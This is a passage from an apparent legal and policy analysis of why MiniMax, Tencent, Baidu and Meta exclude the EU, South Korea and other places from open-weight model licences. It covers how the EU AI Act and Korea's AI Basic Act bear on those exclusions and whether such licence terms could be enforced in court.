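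A third possible reason is that exclusions may help companies sell. A developer could give its weights away where few customers would pay, and steer people in richer markets towards a hosted service or a paid licence. MiniMax could benefit from this, because it sells hosted access everywhere and H3's excluded markets are large and wealthy. Yet it gives the weights away in Japan, Canada and Australia, which are also wealthy, and its licence already limits free commercial use to companies below a revenue threshold. Other Chinese developers that want payment have also set conditions based on revenue. 김 reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell the model as a service and have group revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Alibaba added a revenue-based condition to its largest Qwen 3.8 model in August, and extended it to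 companies selling AI assistants for coding or office work.

The commercial explanation is weaker for Baidu in South Korea. Almost half of the new language models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 were derived from Chinese base models, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen. Baidu would need Korean developers to try Ernie before it could charge them, but the exclusion sends them to Alibaba. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, warned in July that Chinese companies might close their models once openness had served its purpose. So far, Tencent and Baidu have instead moved from restricted licences to Apache 2.0.

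MiniMax's handling of applications could help show whether it excludes jurisdictions out of caution or to sell licences. In its Q&A, MiniMax promises to review each applicant's safeguards, which makes sense if it worries about misuse. Rejecting applicants with weak safeguards even when they offer to pay would point to caution, while approving anyone who pays would point mainly to sales. In the discussion below the Q&A, an account replying to users about the form wrote that applicants "will auto get access". Automatic approval at no charge would fit neither explanation well, though MiniMax might still want each user's name and a signed promise to follow local law.

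If the studios' suit is MiniMax's real reason for excluding the United States, the company should lift the exclusion after it settles or wins. Meta has now started the training that European regulators had held up, so if it kept the EU clause in the licence of a new multimodal open-weight model, the original privacy dispute could hardly be the reason. Correspondence in which Meta offered regulators a release in return for a change in the rules would be much stronger evidence of pressure than its public complaints.

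Outsiders have little evidence beyond the release dates about why Tencent and Baidu exclude particular jurisdictions. If either company again excludes South Korea from an early version and then drops the exclusion from the finished model, an unfinished legal review would become a more likely explanation. If the exclusions appear and disappear regardless of how finished a model is, careless reuse of an old licence would be more likely.

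## What exclusion changes under EU and Korean AI law

A developer can avoid the EU AI Act's duties for a general-purpose model by keeping the model off the EU market. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0 probably achieves this, because it bars both the model and anything built on it from the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4 probably does not, because it lets companies based outside the EU sell products in the EU that contain the model. South Korea's AI law requires much less of a developer that only publishes weights, so such a developer has less reason to exclude the country.

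### Who has duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market (the "provider"), wherever they are established (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is supplied for free.

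The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of how a developer places a model on the market, such as offering it through an API, building it into a chatbot or uploading it to a public repository for download in the EU. The developer that uploads the model is its provider, so the duties for H3 would fall on MiniMax, not Hugging Face.

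A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can produce language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. Training a model with a billion weights on a large dataset takes roughly that many. H3 has 33 billion weights, so it very probably qualifies.

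The current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives every provider of such a model four duties:

- write technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, which the Commission's AI Office can request;
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting copyright owners who have opted out of text and data mining;
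- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risks. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

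### Why the restricted licences miss the open-source exemption

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from the two documentation duties and from having to appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because the weights reveal little about that data. The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

The European Commission considers a licence free and open-source only if it lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission allows developers to verify users for safety reasons, but not to discriminate unfairly against them, "for example on the basis of their country of origin". A licence that grants no rights in the EU's 27 member states, or to anyone who lives there, is very unlikely to meet this standard.

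Most of the restricted licences would be disqualified for other reasons too. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include user thresholds and separate commercial licences. Meta requires a separate licence above 700 million monthly users, and MiniMax requires larger companies to obtain a commercial licence.

A territorial restriction is hard to defend as a safety measure under the guidelines. They allow terms that restrict dangerous applications if the terms are proportionate to the risk and rest on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A territorial restriction bars every application in the excluded territory, whatever its risk. Hunyuan's licence, for example, bars generating a picture in Lyon but not in Geneva, although doing so is equally safe in both cities.

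Apache 2.0 would qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, as long as the developer does not charge for the model. For a model below the systemic-risk threshold, Tencent or Baidu would then need only a copyright policy and a training summary. An effective exclusion would remove these two duties as well, which a developer worried about copyright claims has most reason to avoid. This makes the AI Act a plausible motive for excluding the EU, although both companies soon released closely related models under Apache 2.0 and accepted both duties.

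### When the duties pass to another company

Suppose a company in Singapore downloads a Chinese model, builds it into an app and sells the app in Germany. Under the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the app does, even though its developer never supplied anyone there. Paragraph 59 makes the developer the provider unless it has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into AI systems intended for sale or use in the EU. With such an exclusion, the Singapore company becomes the provider of the model instead. The law firm Freshfields reads the rule the same way.

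This rule goes further than the text of the Act, which defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The Singapore company only downloaded the model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the company could argue that it isn't the provider. If it won, companies could sell products in the EU containing a model for which nobody had provider duties. The Commission wrote the rule to prevent this, and intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines.

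As provider, the Singapore company would owe all four duties for a model it did not train. It could do some of the work from the weights by describing the model's structure, counting its parameters and running tests. It could estimate how much computing the training took if the developer had published enough detail. The European Commission also accepts estimates of energy consumption, and lets companies that have signed its voluntary code of practice record what they don't know when they lack the information for an estimate.

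The training data is a much bigger problem. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation for other companies must cover the data's type and origin and how the developer curated it, none of which the Singapore company can recover from the weights. The developer has the records, but the Act does not oblige it to share them once it is no longer the provider. It is also unclear what a copyright policy would involve for a company that did none of the training.

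Paragraph 59 makes no exception for missing records. The guidelines let providers disclose and justify gaps in their information about training data only for models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025. A company in Singapore that started selling its app later could summarise what the developer has published and explain what is missing, but it would not know whether the Commission would accept this.

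The rule places the duties on the company least able to carry them out. But the Commission's position is defensible, because that company chose to sell the model in the EU even though the developer had refused to license it there. The company may find switching to another model easier than documenting this one.

### Tencent, Meta and the hosted models

Tencent's licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0 comes close to the Commission's wording because its ban on use and distribution in the EU also covers derivative models. If the company in Singapore built its app on Hunyuan, selling the app in Germany would therefore breach the licence and make the company the model's provider under the AI Act.

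The position is less certain if someone in the EU downloads Hunyuan directly. The Commission's guidelines include an exception for developers that exclude the EU, but it appears in the discussion of models first supplied outside the EU. The discussion of models supplied inside the EU contains no such exception, and it lists uploading a model for download there as an example of placing it on the market. Tencent could argue that a file on a website isn't an offer to people whom the licence expressly excludes. The Commission's *Blue Guide* on product rules, to which the guidelines refer, supports that argument because its test for online offers is whether they target customers in the EU. But the guidelines don't specify whether a licence term is enough or whether the developer must also block downloads.

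Meta's exclusion is much harder to call clear and unequivocal, because it makes an exception for end users. A Canadian company may build Llama 4 into an app and sell the app in France, which paragraph 59 requires a developer to rule out. If it does, Meta is probably the provider of Llama 4 in the EU. Meta would then have all four duties, because its licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption.

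The clause keeps Llama 4 from European developers but probably leaves Meta with the duties under EU law, because the end-user exception still lets licensees sell products built on the model in the EU. Meta could answer that it has refused every EU developer and that the exception only spares ordinary customers from breaking a licence they never read, but that purpose doesn't change the exception's effect on the market. Meta could remove the doubt by forbidding licensees to sell in the EU, though this would make Llama much less attractive to companies with European customers. Meta may have expected the clause to protect it better, since it released Llama 4 three months before the Commission published its guidelines.

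MiniMax also still has provider duties for H3 despite excluding the EU, because it sells hosted access to the model there, and offering a model through an API is enough to place it on the market. Publishing a distilled version of the weights separately is unlikely to remove those duties, because the Commission treats everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as the same model.

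That approach could also apply to Baidu. The names suggest that Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview comes from the same pre-training run as the restricted Ernie 5.5 Flash Base. If so, the two count as one model, and Baidu would have become its provider in the EU by publishing the preview under Apache 2.0, despite the restriction on the base model.

MiniMax's decision to publish Music 3 without a territorial restriction is consistent with the Act, though copyright law explains it poorly. Under the guidelines, a model that can only generate music is not general-purpose, however much computing its training took, whereas image and video models usually are. However, MiniMax has not given this as a reason, and it has the Act's duties for H3 anyway because of its hosted service.

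### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

A company that modifies a model can become a provider even if the original developer has not excluded the EU. The European Commission considers the company the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

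For many large language models, a simple formula gives the approximate amount of computing:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*C* is the computing in FLOP, *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One of the Commission's own examples has 1.7 billion weights and 36 trillion tokens:

6 × 1.7 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

A third of that is about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose a company fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens of customer-service conversations, going through them three times:

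6 × 1.7 billion × 300 million ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is about one 40,000th of the threshold. To reach it, the company would have to train on 12 trillion tokens, a third of the number used in the original training. On the Commission's assumptions about the speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, that training would take 1,000 of the chips about three days.

If the company doesn't know how much computing the original took and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. This may be lower than the usual threshold. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the company's threshold falls from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²², 30 times lower. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore reduce the amount of computing at which its users become providers.

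Even the lower threshold is far above what ordinary fine-tuning uses. For a language model with 33 billion weights, it is equivalent to training on about 170 billion tokens. A company that continued pre-training a base model such as Baidu's in a new language might exceed that, but one that adapted it to answer customers' questions would not.

A company that crosses the threshold has lighter duties than the Singapore company in the earlier example. It need only document its changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need only cover the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to have it too, and the company also takes on the safety duties.

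A company that builds an excluded model into a product for the EU can become the provider of the original model under paragraph 59, even if it stays below the threshold. This could happen, for example, to a company that lightly fine-tunes Hunyuan and sells the result in Germany. As a result, a company that spends millions retraining Llama 4 could have less to document than one that installs Hunyuan unchanged.

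### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

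| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content; ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
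| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Meta's deadline for meeting its EU duties on Llama 4 depends on when the model first reached the EU market. If a company outside the EU sold a product containing Llama 4 there between the model's release in April 2025 and 2 August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply. If the first such sale came later, the duties already apply.

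The rules that took effect in December give developers of image and video models another reason for caution. Mayer Brown says the ban also covers systems placed on the EU market without reasonable safety measures against making such images. People with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards, so a developer may doubt that a downloadable model could comply. That would fit MiniMax's stated concern about real people's likenesses.

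The legal risk from publishing weights alone is still uncertain, because the December rules apply to AI systems. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. A company that turned H3 into a video app would clearly be responsible for the app, but it is less clear that MiniMax would be responsible for a system it had not built.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

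South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4 extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so having no office there does not exempt a foreign developer. The Act covers companies that develop and provide AI as well as companies that use someone else's AI in their products and services.

The Korean law's most general duties concern transparency. A company that offers a product based on generative AI must tell users so in advance and label what the product generates. If the output realistically imitates a person, a voice or an event, the label must be clear enough for users to recognise the output as artificial. Further duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to "high-impact" AI in areas like health care, hiring and lending.

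The Act also requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of very large models, which the government's implementing decree defines partly by a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the Commission's formula, a language model with 33 billion weights would reach the Korean threshold only after about 500 trillion tokens of training, 14 times as many as in the Commission's example.

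Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a representative there. The duty applies if a company had revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. Tencent and Baidu easily exceed the total revenue threshold. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

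These duties give a developer little reason to withhold weights in particular. The transparency rules mainly apply to companies that offer a product to users, so a Korean company that built an app on H3 would have to label the app's videos itself. MiniMax has the same duty for its hosted service in Korea. The Act also has no general requirement to publish a summary of training data, which is the main duty a developer can avoid by excluding the EU.

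The Act could still have made developers cautious because it was new. Tencent excluded South Korea from Hunyuan Image 3.0 in September 2025, after the National Assembly passed the Act but before it took effect. A company that expected little income from Korean users of its free weights might well have excluded the country until its lawyers had studied the rules. But the Act was in force when Tencent and Baidu released their later models under Apache 2.0.

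Overall, Tencent's list of excluded places is also a poor match for AI legislation, because it includes the United Kingdom, which had no comparable AI statute when Tencent released Hunyuan Image 3.0.

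## Whether the restrictions can be enforced in court

Suppose a designer in Paris downloads Hunyuan Image 3.0 and sells posters made with it. By its terms, Tencent's licence does not apply in the EU, so the designer probably has no contract with Tencent. The exclusion may therefore have lost Tencent its easier claim, for breach of contract. Tencent would instead have to show that it has a property right in the weights, which it could enforce without a contract. No court has settled whether developers have such a right, and several legal scholars doubt it.

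### Copyright in the weights under American law

American copyright protects only works with a human author. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights probably fail this test. They draw on the US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance on AI-generated material, which compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. A user who describes a picture is not the picture's author, because the machine determines how to carry out the instructions. Henderson and Lemley see training in much the same way. MiniMax's engineers chose H3's data and training method, but the values of its 33 billion weights were not chosen by anyone.

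Another objection to copyright in weights is that they are functional. US copyright does not cover a process, a system or a method of operation, however its inventor writes it down, and weights, the objection goes, serve only to make a model work. McCabe (2026) agrees in *Shadow Derivatives* that weights are functional rather than expressive, but adds that companies have used other routes to gain exclusive control over what their models learn.

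The best argument that copyright protects weights compares them with compiled software. A compiler turns a programmer's text into ones and zeros that people can't read, and American courts have protected the resulting file since *Apple v. Franklin* (1983). Weights are also a file of numbers for a machine, and users copy the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled code still contains what the programmer wrote, whereas weights aren't a translation of text that a person wrote.

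A developer could respond that it has far more control than someone who types a prompt, because it selects the data, corrects the model's answers and repeats the training until the model behaves as intended. This argument might persuade a court on authorship, but it doesn't address the objection about function. Henderson and Lemley therefore seem more likely right than wrong.

Henderson and Lemley also consider an odd workaround. If Tencent trained Hunyuan until it memorised pictures Tencent had drawn itself, every copy of the weights would arguably contain copies of those pictures. They doubt that a developer would try this, because it would have to argue that models store their training data, as the copyright owners suing AI companies already do. The argument would have a better chance in Munich, where the court accepted it in GEMA's case against OpenAI. Making it would be reckless for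 MiniMax while the studios' suit is pending. The argument could also expose users to infringement claims over the weights they download, a risk that *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes.

The software released with a model is easier to protect than its weights, because people wrote it. If the designer ran Tencent's code in Paris, Tencent could sue over that. But users can usually load the weights with other software. H3's page on Hugging Face, for example, gives instructions for Diffusers, a general library for image and video models. MiniMax also cannot claim all of H3's weights as its own. According to Atlas Cloud, H3's encoder is Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, which is under Apache 2.0.

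### Rights in the EU, the UK and South Korea

The same two objections apply under EU copyright law. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* finds the objection about function harder to overcome. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2010 that a component is not original if its technical function dictates its expression, and a weight can only be expressed as a number.

The EU also has a database right, which lasts 15 years and does not require creativity. It protects anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. A database must be a collection of independent items that people can access individually. One weight means little without the others, but the Court accepted a topographical map as a database in 2015, so weights might qualify.

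The investment requirement is a bigger obstacle. In a 2004 case about horse-racing fixtures, the Court held that only money spent on collecting or presenting existing data counts, not money spent on creating data. Training appears to create the weights, but the Wolters Kluwer post argues that it gives structure to information already in the training data. That argument is doubtful because training keeps so little of the data.

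Even if the argument succeeded, the developers that exclude the EU are the least able to use its database right, because the right belongs only to people and companies based there. Tencent and Baidu are Chinese. MiniMax's (2026) training-data summary for another model, M3, lists Nanonoble Pte. Ltd. as the provider and a separate company as its EU representative, which the AI Act requires for providers based outside the EU. Meta has an Irish company, but that company would have to show that it had itself made the investment in Llama.

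British law is more favourable to developers on authorship. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it. For Hunyuan that would presumably be Tencent. The developer would still have to show that weights are a literary work, a category that includes programs and tables, and that they are original. British courts treat a work as original if it is the author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to show for a work without a human author. The UK government has also consulted on abolishing section 9(3).

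Hong Kong has the same rule on computer-generated works, but it does not help Tencent against the designer, because Hong Kong law governs copying in Hong Kong, which Tencent's licence allows, and French law governs the copy in Paris. South Korea's Copyright Act defines a work as a creation that expresses human thoughts or emotions, so a claim there would face the same objection about authorship as in the United States.

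Trade secrecy is no substitute for copyright once a developer has published the weights. Henderson and Lemley explain that a secrecy claim over something shared with the world would depend on an enforceable contract to keep it secret. American laws against hacking and bypassing digital locks are also little use, because a person who downloads a public file does not bypass any protection. Those laws might apply to someone who gives a false location to pass a location check.

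### Who has agreed to the terms

A developer with no property right can still sue people who have promised to follow its terms. American courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a button, but usually not terms that are only linked elsewhere on a site. In a 2025 case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, held that sign-in pages that mention the terms near the button fall between these two.

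Meta requires users to click to accept its licence before downloading Llama from its official repositories, so a developer in Paris who does this makes a contract with Meta's Irish company. But Meta's clause withholds rights from people in the EU without plainly requiring them to promise not to use the model. If the weights are not protected, the developer can use them without Meta's permission. Meta could argue that agreeing to follow the acceptable use policy implies a promise not to use the model, though a court might expect a clearer promise.

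Clause 5(c) of Tencent's licence is a clear promise not to use the model outside the permitted territory, but the licence's opening sentence excludes the EU from the agreement, so the promise may not bind users there. Tencent could argue that this sentence only denies those users any rights, and that anyone who clicks to accept still makes the promise. A Hong Kong court would then have to decide whether Tencent gave something in return, because the common law generally requires this for a promise to be binding. Access to the model file might be enough.

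Many users never click to accept a licence. Tencent's licence treats using the model as acceptance, but a court may not hold someone to terms they never saw. Hugging Face's instructions for H3 are a few lines of code that download the weights when run, and a user can copy the code without opening the licence. A licence that only gives permission needs no agreement. However, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* explains that an acceptable use policy needs either consent or a legal substitute for it. The paper also notes that developers often leave these policies out of the page that describes the model, which weakens any argument that users knew about them.

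The licence is even harder to enforce against people who get the weights from someone else. Henderson and Lemley report that researchers regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. If the Parisian designer downloaded such a copy, Tencent would have no contract with the designer. It could sue whoever uploaded the copy, but only if that person had accepted the licence and Tencent could find them.

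### When US copyright law displaces the contract

American courts may also refuse to enforce a contract that gives a company rights equivalent to copyright. State law governs contracts, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that duplicate its own, a doctrine called preemption. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, because otherwise companies could use contracts to restrict material that Congress had left free for everyone to copy.

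Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract that restricts copying or use. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence, included with a database, that banned commercial use. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the parties to it. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. The court held that Genius, which didn't own the lyrics, was trying to control copying through a contract.

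The territorial clauses look vulnerable under the Genius approach, because every act that clause 5(c) bans, except "use", corresponds to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights. Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful uses have a better chance of being enforced, because they depend on a person's purpose and not just on copying. A territorial clause depends only on where the copying happens.

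Preemption may matter less for these licences than for most. A Hong Kong court applying Hong Kong law to Tencent's licence would have no reason to consider it. California law governs Meta's licence, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Allarcom v. General Instrument* (1995) that US copyright law did not displace state-law claims over an infringement completed in Canada. By that reasoning, US copyright law would not displace a claim over copying in Paris. Preemption is more likely to matter if MiniMax sues an American user of H3 in an American court.

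### Limits on the licence and promises by the user

If weights are protected by copyright, the wording of a territorial restriction determines whether someone who breaks it infringes that copyright or only breaches a contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company copied free software for model railways without the credits and notices that its licence required. An appeals court held that these requirements were conditions of the permission to copy, because the licence allowed copying "provided that" users met them. The company's copying could therefore infringe the copyright, and the author could seek a court order to stop it.

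*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned a program that played World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned such programs in its terms. The Ninth Circuit held that players who broke their promise not to use them did not infringe Blizzard's copyright, because the ban had nothing to do with copying, adapting or distributing the game. Otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement by banning it in the licence.

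Under these cases, the restrictions on the weights probably limit the permission itself. Tencent grants its rights "for the Territory only" and describes use elsewhere as unlicensed. A person who downloads Hunyuan in Paris copies it, and running it makes another copy in memory, so the restriction concerns acts that copyright covers. Meta's clause is even clearer, because it grants excluded users no rights. This drafting would serve both developers well if weights were ordinary software. But if copyright does not protect the weights, a licensee does not need permission to copy them, so going beyond the licence does not infringe copyright.

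### Local laws that could override the licence

Even if the developer has a right in the weights, European law may allow some uses without permission. Under the EU's Software Directive, a person with the right to use a program may study and test how it works, and a contract cannot take this away. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2012 that a licensee may study and test a program even for purposes the licence does not allow. But an excluded user has no right to use the program. The rule would be more useful to an engineer in an American company's Berlin office, whom Meta allows to use Llama 4. The rule also applies only if weights count as a computer program.

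The exceptions for text and data mining could help more. The law defines mining as automated analysis of digital text or data to find information such as patterns, which arguably includes analysing a model's weights. According to DLA Piper's *Can AI training result in copyright infringement* (2026), one exception covers scientific research on works the researcher can lawfully access. This exception is for research organisations and cultural institutions, and a licence cannot remove it. The directive's preamble counts material freely available online as lawfully accessible, so a university in Lyon could argue that it may download Hunyuan's weights to analyse them.

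However, the research exception does not cover copyright in computer programs. If a court treated weights as a program, the university would have to rely on the general mining exception, which covers programs and is also open to companies. Developers can opt out of that exception, but for online material the opt-out normally has to be machine-readable, and it is unclear whether a territorial clause would count. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) describes existing opt-outs as unstandardised. Neither exception clearly lets the designer generate posters, because that uses the model instead of analysing it.

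In the UK, people with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis even if their contract forbids it, but only for non-commercial research.

A hobbyist who had accepted Meta's terms might be able to challenge the exclusion under consumer law. Under EU law an unfair term does not bind a consumer, but the rest of the contract usually survives, so if a court struck out the exclusion, the worldwide licence in the main agreement would remain. Meta would reply that the exclusion defines what it is offering, and courts do not normally review such terms for fairness if they are clear. The hobbyist could answer that the exclusion is not clear, because Meta put it in a separate document that contradicts the word "worldwide". Consumer law would not help a company. Striking out Tencent's exclusion would not obviously extend the licence to the excluded places, because Tencent's grant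 itself covers only the permitted territory.

The EU's Geo-blocking Regulation is probably irrelevant. It restricts discrimination between customers in different EU countries. For example, a German shop cannot refuse to sell to a Belgian because of where they live. Meta and Tencent treat all 27 EU countries alike. Even a licence that excluded only Germany might fall outside the main ban, which exempts online services that mainly provide copyright works.

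### Forum, remedies and proof

Tencent requires disputes to go to Hong Kong courts under Hong Kong law, and Meta requires California courts and law. According to Atlas Cloud, H3's licence also specifies Hong Kong law and courts and names Nanonoble as the licensor. MiniMax chose Singapore law in an earlier licence, so the governing law can differ from model to model.

These clauses bind only people who have accepted the agreement. Tencent would ordinarily sue the Parisian designer for copyright infringement in a French court, which would apply French copyright law whatever the licence provides. If Tencent won a contract case in Hong Kong, it would still need a French court to recognise the judgment before it could collect money from the designer in France.

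A developer that sues may recover too little money to justify the case. Contract damages depend on a loss, and Tencent loses no licence fee when someone in Paris uses a model that it gives away in Geneva. MiniMax could argue that it lost a fee, because Comfy sells commercial licences for local use of H3. In the United States, a copyright owner can claim statutory damages without proving a loss, but generally only if it registered the work before the infringement began. The Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced without human creativity, so a developer may have trouble registering weights.

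Tencent and MiniMax also require licensees to cover claims that others bring against the companies because of the licensee's use. This protection could be worth more to them than damages for the breach itself. If a licensee took H3 from Singapore to Los Angeles and Disney sued MiniMax over the resulting videos, MiniMax could try to recover its costs from the licensee, but it could not do this with someone who had never accepted the licence.

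Copyright would give the developer a better remedy, a court order requiring the user to stop using the weights. Tencent can also end a licence and require the licensee to delete the model, but this affects only someone who had permission to use it.

To enforce a territorial restriction in court, the developer first has to find out who is using the model and where. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* points out that open-weight developers, unlike hosts of closed models, often have no practical way to monitor use. A designer who runs Hunyuan on a home computer and publishes only the posters made with it is very hard to detect. A company that sells an app is easier to catch, especially if it follows the rest of the licence. H3's licence requires commercial products to display the name "MiniMax H3" prominently, so a French company that complied with this clause would publicly reveal that it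 was breaching the territorial restriction.

### Claims over outputs

The developer's position is weakest when only a picture or video crosses the border. Tencent and MiniMax both disclaim rights in outputs, and American law probably wouldn't have given them any. If anyone is the author, the user who edited the picture is the more likely candidate. Tencent therefore has no claim against someone who later buys the picture, because that buyer has no contract with it.

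An American court might refuse to enforce even the licensee's promise. Tencent would be using a contract to control the display of something it does not own, and Genius's claim failed because it tried to do the same. In 2024 a California judge dismissed claims by X, the social media company, against a firm that had copied public posts by X's users. He held that X could not use its terms to create a private copyright system for posts it did not own.

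The restrictions may be easier to enforce under Hong Kong law. Courts that follow English law often order people to keep a promise not to do something, even if breaking it causes no measurable loss. *Doherty v. Allman* (1878) supports such orders. Tencent could therefore ask a Hong Kong court to forbid a licensed studio from showing a film in Munich, and the request might well succeed against a large studio with business in Hong Kong. But Tencent makes users "solely responsible" for outputs, and it is hard to see what it would gain by suing a customer over a film screening.

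### The record of enforcement

There appears to be no public record of a developer enforcing a territorial clause through a lawsuit, a takedown notice or a warning letter. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no developer had sought damages or a court order for a breach of any of its AI terms, although some had suspended accounts. They cite a takedown notice that Meta sent to GitHub, a code-sharing site, in March 2023 after its first LLaMA model leaked. That notice did not concern a territorial exclusion, because LLaMA was then available only to approved researchers. Takedown notices rest on a copyright claim, but a website may remove a file without a court deciding whether the claim is valid.

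The lack of cases is weak evidence that the clauses would fail. Companies often settle disputes privately, and H3's licence dates only from August 2026. Developers also have reasons to avoid a test case, since losing would establish that anyone may copy their weights and winning might strengthen the terms that websites use to stop AI companies from collecting training data.

A clause can also change what people do even if no court enforces it. In a comment on MiniMax's licence Q&A, one user wrote that nothing stops people in the excluded countries from downloading H3 and that "only companies will comply not to risk it". Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, treats the licence as the first legal issue to check and recommends tracing the licensing history of weights obtained from third parties. A company that follows this advice will probably avoid H3 in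 Berlin even if MiniMax would lose in court. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Red Hat lawyer Richard Fontana says such licences add risk partly because they are unclearly drafted.

Henderson and Lemley think many AI terms should be unenforceable because they discourage research and competition and give companies control over things they don't own. They accept that developers would lose a tool against misuse, but want legislators to decide which uses to ban. Their argument is especially strong against territorial clauses, which bar harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. A penalty would address the effect of doubtful clauses on cautious people who never challenge them, which a court defeat cannot do.

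| Claim | What the developer needs | How strong it looks |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright in weights | Human authorship, and expression beyond function | Weak, but untested |
| EU copyright in weights | Originality that technical function does not dictate | Weak |
| UK copyright in weights | Weights that count as an original literary work | Uncertain; authorship is easier to show |
| EU database right | A maker based in the EU and investment in more than creating data | Very weak for the current developers |
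| Copyright in the accompanying code | Proof that the user copied that code | Good, but users can often avoid the code |
| Trade secrecy | Weights that are still secret | Almost none after publication |
| Contract with an excluded user who clicked | A clear promise and an agreement that applies to that user | Doubtful for both Meta and Tencent |
| Contract with a licensee who takes the model into excluded territory | Proof of acceptance and of where the use took place | Fairly good, but damages may be small |
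| Contract with someone who got the weights elsewhere | Proof that this person also accepted the terms | Very weak without it |
| Contract with a licensee over outputs | A binding promise and proof of display in excluded territory | Possible in Hong Kong, doubtful in the United States |
| Any claim over outputs against a later recipient | A right in the output or a separate promise | Almost none |

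## Download blocks, mirrors and export controls

A developer that doubts it could enforce a territorial restriction in court can block downloads instead. When Meta released Llama 3.2, it used a location block on Hugging Face to prevent downloads from the EU. MiniMax released H3 on the same site under a licence that excludes four markets, but apparently did not restrict downloads. Others have since posted copies of both models on pages that neither company controls.

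### Meta's gate and MiniMax's open page

Hugging Face lets developers gate a model page. Users must then share their username and email address with the developer before they can download the files, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, and the developer can ask for more information. The developer can block the EU with one further setting. CharlieBoyer, a Hugging Face staff member, turned it on in a test page called *gated* by adding one line to the page's description file.

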